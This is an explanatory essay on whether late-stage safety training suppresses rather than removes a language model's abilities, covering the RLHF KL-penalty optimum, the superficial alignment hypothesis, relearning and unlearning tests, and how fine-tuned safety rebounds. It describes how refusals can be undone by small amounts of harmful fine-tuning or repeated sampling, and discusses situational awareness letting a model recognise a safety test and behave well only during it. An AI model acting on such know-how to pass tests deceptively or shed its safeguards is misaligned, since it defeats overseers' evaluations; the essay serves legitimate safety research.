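# Why mitigations applied late in training may change a model's behaviour but not its capabilities

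## How a model is trained and what counts as a capability

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers adjust in stages during training. The model gains most of its knowledge in the first stage, from a very large collection of text. Most safety training, such as teaching it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, comes afterwards. Many researchers suspect that these late mitigations (measures meant to lower a risk) change what a model usually does but leave what it can do more or less intact. If so, a dangerous ability could survive safety training and reappear under the right prompt or after a little more training. Whether they are right depends partly on what "can do" means.

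### The stages of a training run

Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data, the intermediate versions and the running times. Its training began with pretraining, in which the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This objective does not include helpfulness or safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version used about 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 44 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs).

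Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which two models received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but only Tülu 3 responded with an answer rather than a continuation of the text.

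Mid-training comes next in many runs. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, but on selected or synthetic documents. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts among its targets. Olmo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs and took about a day and a half. Its developers included instructions and worked reasoning in the mix to prepare the model for later stages, so mid-training partly overlaps with them.

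Everything after that is post-training. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on example conversations. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only predictions of the assistant's answers count. The adjustments to the model are also smaller. For an earlier Olmo model, Lambert gives a peak learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment) thirty times smaller in supervised fine-tuning than in pretraining.

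Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement, and a language model pushed too hard towards a high score can drift into repetition or nonsense. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

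$$\text{reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model in training} \,\|\, \text{frozen copy})$$

The frozen copy is the model from an earlier point in training, usually just before RLHF. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The penalty is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and largest when the model in training favours an answer to which the copy gave almost no probability. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Making a rare answer common, by raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.5, incurs a penalty of 2.76 before multiplication by $\beta$. That is about four times the penalty of 0.69 for suppressing a common answer by lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.001.

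In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as mathematics or code, and the model earns a reward when an answer passes. The program replaces the model of human preferences. Olmo 3's post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, then used a method that learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and ended with reinforcement learning of this kind. Post-training took about nine days, compared with about 47 for everything before it.

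### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The Llama and Tülu answers differ far more in tendency than in knowledge. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines terms for this distinction. A system's "absolute capabilities" are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of resources and opportunities. Its "contextual capabilities" are what it could do right now with the resources it has, and its "reachable capabilities" also include what it could do with resources it might obtain. The paper's example is a system that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find a calculator. A propensity is a tendency to express one behaviour over another. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, usually refused requests for harmful content politely, but users who found the right trick prompt could get the content. By these definitions,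 the model had the capability to produce harmful content and a propensity not to.

For judging a safety measure, it is useful to define capability in a sense close to the absolute one, as what a model can do under some prompt, with some tool or after a small amount of further training, whether or not it normally does it. The amount of training has to be small because with enough of it a model could learn almost any skill from scratch, and it would be odd to say that it had the skill all along. Elicitation is any effort to make a model show the most it can do.

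A model can score poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because it has an unhelpful tendency, or propensity, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a one per cent chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both answer wrongly even if they can easily do the arithmetic. In the paper's formal treatment, more capability always raises the chance of success, whereas a propensity helps only within a certain range and hurts when it is too weak or too strong. Similarly, when a model refuses to answer a test of dangerous knowledge, the evaluator records a failure even though the model may still have the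 knowledge.

That knowledge belongs to what researchers often call the world model, the network's internal representation of facts about the world and how they connect. The nearest term in Sharkey and colleagues' framework is "mechanistic structure", the algorithms the network implements internally. They point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has an ability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one. If auditors could inspect a system's internals and see that it had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that no prompt would elicit instructions for a bioweapon. Sharkey and colleagues judged the inspection methods available when they wrote inadequate for making such claims confidently.

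### Suppressed or removed

A harmless example is the ability to write German, which a model can learn from pretraining on web text. Suppose its developer wants an English-only product and fine-tunes it on thousands of conversations in which the user writes in German and the assistant replies in English. Afterwards the model almost always answers in English. Its propensity to answer in German has dropped to about zero, but its capability to write German may not have changed at all. If it is given the first half of a German sentence to finish, it may well continue in German. Its world model, in which *Hund* and *dog* name the same animal, has probably survived too. The new behaviour depends on that world model, because the model needs it to understand the questions.

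This would be suppression, meaning that the ability has become unlikely to appear. If the ability had been removed, the model would have to learn German again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning (training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model), places weakened knowledge, which can still be partly recovered, between suppression and removal. It reserves "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. An earlier survey, *SoK* (2025), notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may damage its other abilities, and that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Many methods are deliberately designed only to suppress knowledge.

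The from-scratch standard suggests a way to tell whether the English-only model has lost its German or only suppresses it. Researchers call this a relearning test, and it compares the model with a twin trained in the same way on the same text, but with all the German taken out. Both are then fine-tuned on the same hundred German sentences. The twin will pick up the words in those sentences and little else. If the English-only model begins to use German words that appear nowhere in the hundred sentences, it must have had them already, and the earlier training had only suppressed them. If it learns as slowly as the twin, the earlier training had removed its German.

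*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers edited a model to stop it producing a secret it had memorised, then trained it on the secret again. The secret came back after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited; the unedited model needed two. They concluded that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that had never memorised a short secret might also learn it quickly. Better evidence came from a probe, a simple detector applied to the model's internal activity, which still detected the memorised secret perfectly after the edit. When the researchers instead trained the edited model on related background text that did not contain the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 for all fifty steps. Suppression can therefore survive ordinary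 further training and still be undone within a few steps by training aimed at the hidden material.

Another approach is to intervene inside the network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) does this with image classifiers trained to forget a category. It takes the internal features that marked the category in the original network, puts them into the altered one and checks whether recognition returns. If it does, the later layers can still use those features. This is weaker evidence about whether the earlier layers still produce them, since the restored features come from the original network. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a network small enough to analyse in detail, which compresses a list of features into a shorter code and then reconstructs the list. In one setting, the researchers freeze the half that produces the code and train only the other half to stop reconstructing a feature.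 The code still contains whatever it contained before, so the feature's absence from the output does not show that it was removed from the network.

### Three claims, and two meanings of "late"

"Late training changes behaviour but not capabilities" bundles together three claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

- Late training deletes little.
- Late training adds little.
- What late training changes is easy to reverse.

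Late training might add a lot of ability without deleting any, for example if reinforcement learning greatly improved a model's mathematics and left its German intact. It might also suppress an ability in a way that is very hard to undo, even though the model still has the ability. Whether late training deletes abilities and how easily its effects can be reversed matter most to anyone who relies on a model's refusals. How much ability late training adds matters because it affects where in the training run a dangerous ability came from.

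Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, described it as generally accepted that fine-tuning mostly modulates general capabilities without significantly increasing them. Sharkey and colleagues had earlier written that instruction tuning and RLHF "drastically change" both capabilities and propensities, and cited a fine-tuning method that greatly improved results on various tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining computation. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to settle whether fine-tuning adds capabilities. Lambert describes a small model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. He long interpreted such gains as elicitation, meaning that post-training draws out what the base model already held. This view is related to the "superficial alignment hypothesis"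 that alignment training mostly teaches format. He now expects the elicitation interpretation to hold only for light post-training.

"Late" training can mean training that comes last or training that uses little computation. For a while, post-training was both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or about 0.2 per cent as much. DeepSeek later used 147,000 hours of reinforcement learning to train R1 from the same base, about 5 per cent of the pretraining figure by Lambert's estimate. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 to 28 per cent as the budget grows. Cursor, which makes programming tools, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training this coding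 model took more computation than pretraining its base. Its *Composer* page says 85 per cent of the computation for the later Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL" on top of an open base model, though some of that may be continued pretraining.

A model like Composer gets too much late training for us to call that training shallow on the basis of its amount. The order of training might still be a reason to call it shallow, because even a very long final stage starts from a network that pretraining has already shaped. Pistillo and Villalobos note that pretraining and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects, so the operations alone don't settle in advance whether late training is shallow.

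The order of training also limits what a developer can do after discovering a dangerous ability. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities throughout training as well as after it, but a base model that only continues text is awkward to test, and an ability may become obvious only once post-training has made the model usable. Suppose a developer on Olmo 3's timetable finds on day 50 that its model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. If the model gained the ability in the last few days, the developer can return to a saved version from the week before and post-train it differently. If the ability came from pretraining, the developer can either remove the dangerous material from the data and repeat most of the previous 47 days, or make changes late in training.

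## Theoretical reasons to expect late training to be shallow

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that changing a model late in training would remove a dangerous ability, although it would cost far less than repeating pretraining. The most precise reason comes from the KL penalty in RLHF, which makes the training objective simple enough to solve by hand.

### The best possible result under a KL penalty

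Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For each prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen copy of the model from before RLHF, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence.

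Lambert gives the solution step by step. Both sums are averages over the same probabilities, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the denominators do not add up to 1 over all the answers. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x)$, fixes that and changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is the divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled denominators. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

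$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

At the optimum, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that for some prompt the frozen copy gives a dangerous answer 20 per cent of the time. In 15 per cent of cases the answer is accurate and in 5 per cent it contains a mistake that makes it useless. The reward model scores every dangerous answer 5 points below a harmless one, and $\beta$ is 1. Since $e^{-5}$ is about 1/148, the numbers come out like this:

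| Answer | Before RLHF | Reward | Before rescaling | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 0 | 0.80000 | 99.83% |
| Dangerous and accurate | 15% | −5 | 0.00101 | 0.126% |
| Dangerous but wrong | 5% | −5 | 0.00034 | 0.042% |

Dangerous answers fall from 20 per cent to about 0.17 per cent, which is a large improvement for ordinary use. But the accurate and the wrong dangerous answer become less likely by the same factor, so the accurate one is still three times as likely. The optimum therefore preserves whatever information the frozen copy contained about which dangerous answers work. Someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times has about an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

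The penalty divides the odds of a dangerous answer by a fixed amount, so the wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. If a different wording raises the frozen copy's chance of a dangerous answer from 20 to 99 per cent, the same penalty lowers it only to 40 per cent. A second round of training, starting from the new model and giving dangerous answers 5 extra points, would exactly reverse the change and restore the original 20 per cent.

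Shanahan (2022) made a similar point informally in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He says a fine-tuned model still represents the statistics of human writing, only "slightly skewed". His example is an imaginary politician called Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a raw model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or an insult. If the raters favour neutrality, the fine-tuned model might continue with "a well-known politician". By the formula, RLHF has raised the probability of a phrase that already had some probability under the raw model.

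### Limits of the formula

The formula describes the model's outputs, not its weights. Many different networks could produce the same probabilities, and they need not store the same knowledge. A model at the exact optimum does have to keep the 3:1 ratio between accurate and wrong dangerous answers, so it cannot have lost everything that distinguishes them. However, the KL penalty gives this knowledge very little protection, because the objective would get worse by only about 0.0002 if training scrambled the knowledge so that the two kinds of answer became equally likely. The reward treats accurate and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't push the network to destroy the knowledge either. Survival seems like the default outcome, but the formula does not prove it.

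The argument also assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice, reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it produces. An answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never come up, so the reward model never scores it. Whether RLHF suppresses that answer depends on how well training on other answers generalises.

A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the effect of a given penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a penalty of 5 works like a penalty of 50, and the chance of a dangerous answer falls to about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, too low for any realistic amount of sampling to produce one. A small $\beta$ also weakens the idea that RLHF can't add anything new. The formula can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but language models normally give every possible text some probability, so when $\beta$ is small, a modest reward can make an astronomically unlikely answer common.

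Calling the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ can be misleading, too. Lambert notes that the copy is most often a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The penalty then does nothing to keep the model close to the true base model. If a developer runs two rounds like the one in the example and freezes a new copy between them, the chance of a dangerous answer drops to about 0.001 per cent. After many such rounds, the model may have moved quite far from the base model.

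Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives all of the probability to the highest-scoring answers. Even then, reinforcement learning seems to keep the model fairly close to where it started. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that how much a model forgot about earlier tasks closely tracked its KL divergence from the starting model. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it trained on the model's own answers, which the model was already reasonably likely to write.

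Supervised fine-tuning can change a model much more. In a street-navigation test by Chu and colleagues (2025), models were trained to use directions such as "north" and "east", then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, whereas supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 per cent. Lambert interprets this drop as a sign that fine-tuning destroyed spatial reasoning the base model already had. The score alone isn't enough to show that, since a model with its reasoning intact would score just as badly if it had a strong habit of answering "north" or "east".

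Shanahan argues in a thought experiment that, with an astronomical number of human raters and enough time, RLHF could start from random text and eventually produce a model as capable as one from ordinary pretraining. If so, human feedback is not inherently shallow, and any shallowness must come from the starting point, the penalty and the amount of training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

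*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) introduced the best-known version of the idea that late training is shallow, the superficial alignment hypothesis, and supported it with experiments rather than algebra. The hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with its users. If alignment is mostly about style, a small number of examples should be enough to teach it.

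To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning or human preference data. The examples came mainly from question-and-answer forums and from people who wrote them for the purpose. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The resulting model followed instructions well.

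Lin and colleagues (2024) later got a base model to behave like an assistant without fine-tuning, by putting an explanation of the task and a few example answers before the user's question. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count this as one of three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis, alongside fine-tuning on few examples and fine-tuning that changes few parameters. It may be the most direct of the three, because if a prompt alone can bring out a behaviour, the base model was already capable of it.

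Acting as an assistant is only one ability, though, and it might be unusually easy to bring out. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises research comparing the token probabilities of base and chat models. It concludes that much of the difference lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

Raghavendra and colleagues reached a similar view in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The model trained on task examples did far better at that task than the one trained on the same number of LIMA examples. So the LIMA examples, which mainly teach style, had not brought out everything the model could do. But a model seems unlikely to learn school mathematics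 from 1,000 examples. This result seems to be better evidence that post-training involves more than format than it is that the model lacked the underlying ability.

Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its scores on chat benchmarks, but that those gains do not always carry over to harder skills. He points out that Meta did not train its Llama chat models on the LIMA data alone. Base models can also learn to write out long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and then improve on a range of other reasoning tests. Lambert gives preference training as another example in *Lecture 9*. In Tülu 3, it made the model chattier but also improved its mathematics, coding and instruction-following. He acknowledges that earlier efforts had a worse record. Qwen's developers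 reported in 2023 that preference training pleased human judges but lowered benchmark scores.

### How much information does late training add?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think that much of this disagreement comes from the hypothesis never having defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Their replacement is a quantity called task complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task:

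$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\text{len}(P)$ is the length of program $P$ in bits. Take the task of solving 90 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program that did this unaided would have to understand English, plan a solution and carry it out, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version asks how long the program needs to be if it can use a language model with weights $\theta$ free of charge:

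$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

With access to a pretrained model, the program might only have to load the model and put a few well-chosen sentences before each question. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can calculate $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ exactly, because there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. But any program that works gives an upper limit. Some of the programs built to find such a limit contained a prompt. Others contained compressed training examples, and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. The longest contained extra weights to attach to the model. Standard software libraries did not count towards a program's length.

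The programs were short. Without them, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. A program of about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4. By comparison, that model's pretraining data came to an estimated 23.7 terabytes.

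This also gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues a reply to Raghavendra and Lambert, whom they read as expecting that, if the hypothesis is true, a little training will quickly take a model to its best score. Because $\delta$ is part of the definition, the hypothesis can hold even if a model needs very little added information to reach a good score and much more to reach an excellent one. Even the longest programs barely improved on Olmo 3 32B's 78.4 per cent. This reply makes the hypothesis less definite, however. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial, and they decline to choose a cut-off.

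They then ran the same measurements on models at different points in training. With random weights, the best score they could get from Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent. After pretraining it was 67.6 per cent, but this took a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes, roughly 500 times shorter, hardly changed the score. For SmolLM3, the program shrank from 6.2 gigabytes, but this starting figure is probably much too high. It is roughly the size of all the model's weights, and a program that stored the training examples and repeated the fine-tuning should be far shorter.

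Post-training also raised the scores, so it did more than shorten the program. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K, for example, rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. The post-training data included GSM8K training examples, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the effect.

Late training can therefore add little information and still make an ability far easier to reach, just as a six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits but lets someone open a safe. A short stretch of post-training might turn a dangerous ability that was hard to use into one that anyone can use by asking a simple question. A mitigation that makes the ability hard to reach again might also fail as soon as someone finds a few hundred bytes of the right text.

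Finding those bytes could still be difficult. Task complexity measures the length of the finished program and does not include the work of discovering it, which in some of these experiments involved training on hundreds of thousands of examples. A long search protects against casual users, but less so once somebody has succeeded, because a program that short is easy to share.

### Why fine-tuned models might revert

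If late training adds only a little information to the very large amount a model already holds, further training might easily undo it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns this intuition into a theory, starting from the fact that predicting text well and compressing it well are the same problem. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict its data therefore amounts to looking for the shortest encoding of that data.

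A model with a limited number of parameters cannot encode all its training data perfectly. It can best reduce the total encoded length by favouring the patterns that take up most of the data. Ji and colleagues compare pretraining data to a large city and alignment data to one of several villages in the same region, where sending resources to the city first maximises total output.

Their main theorem considers three sets of data: $D_1$ from pretraining, a much smaller set $D_2$ from alignment, and a still smaller set $D_3$ from some later round of fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. As $D_3$ grows, both get worse, but at very different rates:

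$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is $k$ times as large as the alignment set, what the model learned in alignment deteriorates roughly $k$ times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put Olmo 3 7B's training at 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, so $k$ would be about 130. Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much more.

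The theorem treats the model as a compressor of all three sets together, so the order in which the model saw them doesn't affect the result. This limits what the theorem can show about late training, because real training happens in sequence and the most recent data can have an outsized influence. Taken literally, the theorem is about small amounts of training rather than late training. It would apply just as well to a few safety documents mixed into pretraining, and much less to a model with a very large post-training stage. It also depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers list as their main theoretical limitation.

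The experiments fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. In one, researchers saved versions of a model at successive points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. The two directions also used different text, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

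In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this pattern to a restoring force that grows as alignment moves the model further from its stable pretrained state. But the second round of training used unsafe answers, so a return to the pretrained state is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. Experiments with abilities that researchers planted can test for such a return more directly.

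Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked at what happens during each step of fine-tuning. They define an alignment score as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and split the change in that score into two parts. The driving force depends on the new training data. The rebound force depends on the model's current state, and in the simplest version of their theory it is

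$$-\,p \sum_i (a_i)^2 \;+\; (1-p)\sum_i (b_i)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of an acceptable answer, $a_i$ is the probability of each possible next token given that the answer will be acceptable, and $b_i$ is the same for unacceptable answers. A sum of squares is large when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose a model is 90 per cent safe, and its unsafe answers could begin with any of ten equally likely words. If every safe answer begins with the same word, the rebound force is −0.89. If safe answers also have ten equally likely beginnings, it is only −0.08. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore lose its safety more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

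This explanation differs from the one Ji and colleagues give. In supervised fine-tuning, the two forces together come from the gap between the probabilities in the training data and the model's own, which is the ordinary error that training tries to reduce. The explanation does not explicitly involve the pretraining data. The force also acts only when somebody trains the model further, so an aligned model left alone will not drift back. It works in both directions. When models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave were then trained on harmless answers, most of the misbehaviour disappeared within a few steps.

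Tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B supported the prediction about stock refusals. Models that had learned safety from narrower data lost it faster, even when the second round of training used general instructions unrelated to safety. This loss is harder to explain as the model simply learning to give unsafe answers. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning of fairly small models. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly and say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

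Huang and colleagues also found that reversing the effects of fine-tuning did not fully undo them. They trained models in one direction, reversed the change until the score was roughly back to its starting value, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned. As in a relearning test, this suggests that later fine-tuning had hidden the effects of earlier fine-tuning without erasing them. The result held for both safe behaviour and misbehaviour. They therefore advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone, since a model that has stopped misbehaving may need only a few steps of harmful training to start again.

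## What Berglund et al. found in 2023, and what they did not test

Huang and colleagues looked for hidden traces of training by teaching a model a behaviour, reversing it and teaching it again. Another approach is to train two models on different texts, put both through the same reinforcement learning and compare the results. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. The paper does not test whether RLHF changes what a model does but leaves its capabilities and world model intact. People sometimes cite it as evidence for that claim, and one of its experiments is relevant.

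### Situational awareness and out-of-context reasoning

The researchers wanted to predict when language models would become situationally aware. By their definition, a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, and can recognise which of those stages it is in. The knowledge must also be "self-locating", meaning the model applies it to itself. They give the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He knows the fact but won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

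A model with situational awareness could recognise a safety test and behave well only during it. It might have learned how the test works from a research paper in its pretraining data, even if nothing in the test mentions that paper. Berglund and colleagues use the term out-of-context reasoning for recalling facts from training and using them when the prompt does not directly relate to them. In-context learning, by contrast, relies on instructions or examples in the prompt. They focus on a "sophisticated" form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a training document influences the model's answer even though seeing how it relates to the prompt takes real understanding. They regard this ability as a building block of situational awareness that they could measure in models too weak to have full situational awareness.

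### Chatbots the models had only read about

In the first experiment, the researchers invented seven chatbots and described the task each one performs. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German. They fine-tuned base models on the descriptions and then asked the models how each chatbot would respond to questions. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German, and the test prompt did not mention German, so a model had to act on the description it was trained on.

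After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3-175B, the largest model in the test, scored at most 6 per cent across the seven tasks. It had scored 2 per cent before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent when they used ChatGPT to write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Adding 50 example conversations for each of three other chatbots raised it to 37 per cent with the researchers' standard prompt. Example conversations without paraphrases did not help.

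Larger models did better. With both paraphrases and examples, accuracy on the standard prompt rose from 10 per cent for the smallest of four GPT-3 models to 37 per cent for the largest, and a different set of tasks produced a similar pattern. Even the smallest model could learn to recite the descriptions, so the main difference was in acting on them. The averages hide a lot of variation between tasks, though:

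| Chatbot | Task | GPT-3-175B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 76% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 15% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% | 2% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 9% |
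| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 1% |

Quokka's task requires little more than repeating a phrase from its description, so a high score on it is weak evidence of reasoning. Pangolin's score of zero is also weak evidence that GPT-3 could not do the task. In a harder version of the experiment, the prompt referred to each chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant from a company called Latent. The model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that Latent made Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best average score was 9 per cent, from LLaMA-13B. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

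The second experiment tested whether a model can learn which sources to believe. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that showed which outlet was right. The researchers then asked GPT-3-175B about the other 20. It gave the TechNews version 98 per cent of the time when TechNews had always been right, and 92 per cent of the time when TechNews had been right in three-quarters of cases. Here the model only had to repeat a description. Early attempts to get models to act on the description from the more reliable outlet were inconclusive.

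### A hidden bonus for German

Only the third experiment used reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta, on about 3,100 short documents, most of them paraphrased descriptions of ten chatbots. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same documents without the 300 that described Pangolin. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, in which the prompt asked how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The reward for a reply $y$ was

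$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

Here $\text{sentiment}(y)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply is, and $\text{German}(y)$ is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and contained no hint of the bonus for German, so a model was unlikely to find the bonus by accident.

The copy that had not read about Pangolin never found the bonus. It learned to write enthusiastic reviews, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the copy that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88 per cent of the time, and its reward was about 9.2. These figures are averages over 50 runs per copy, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

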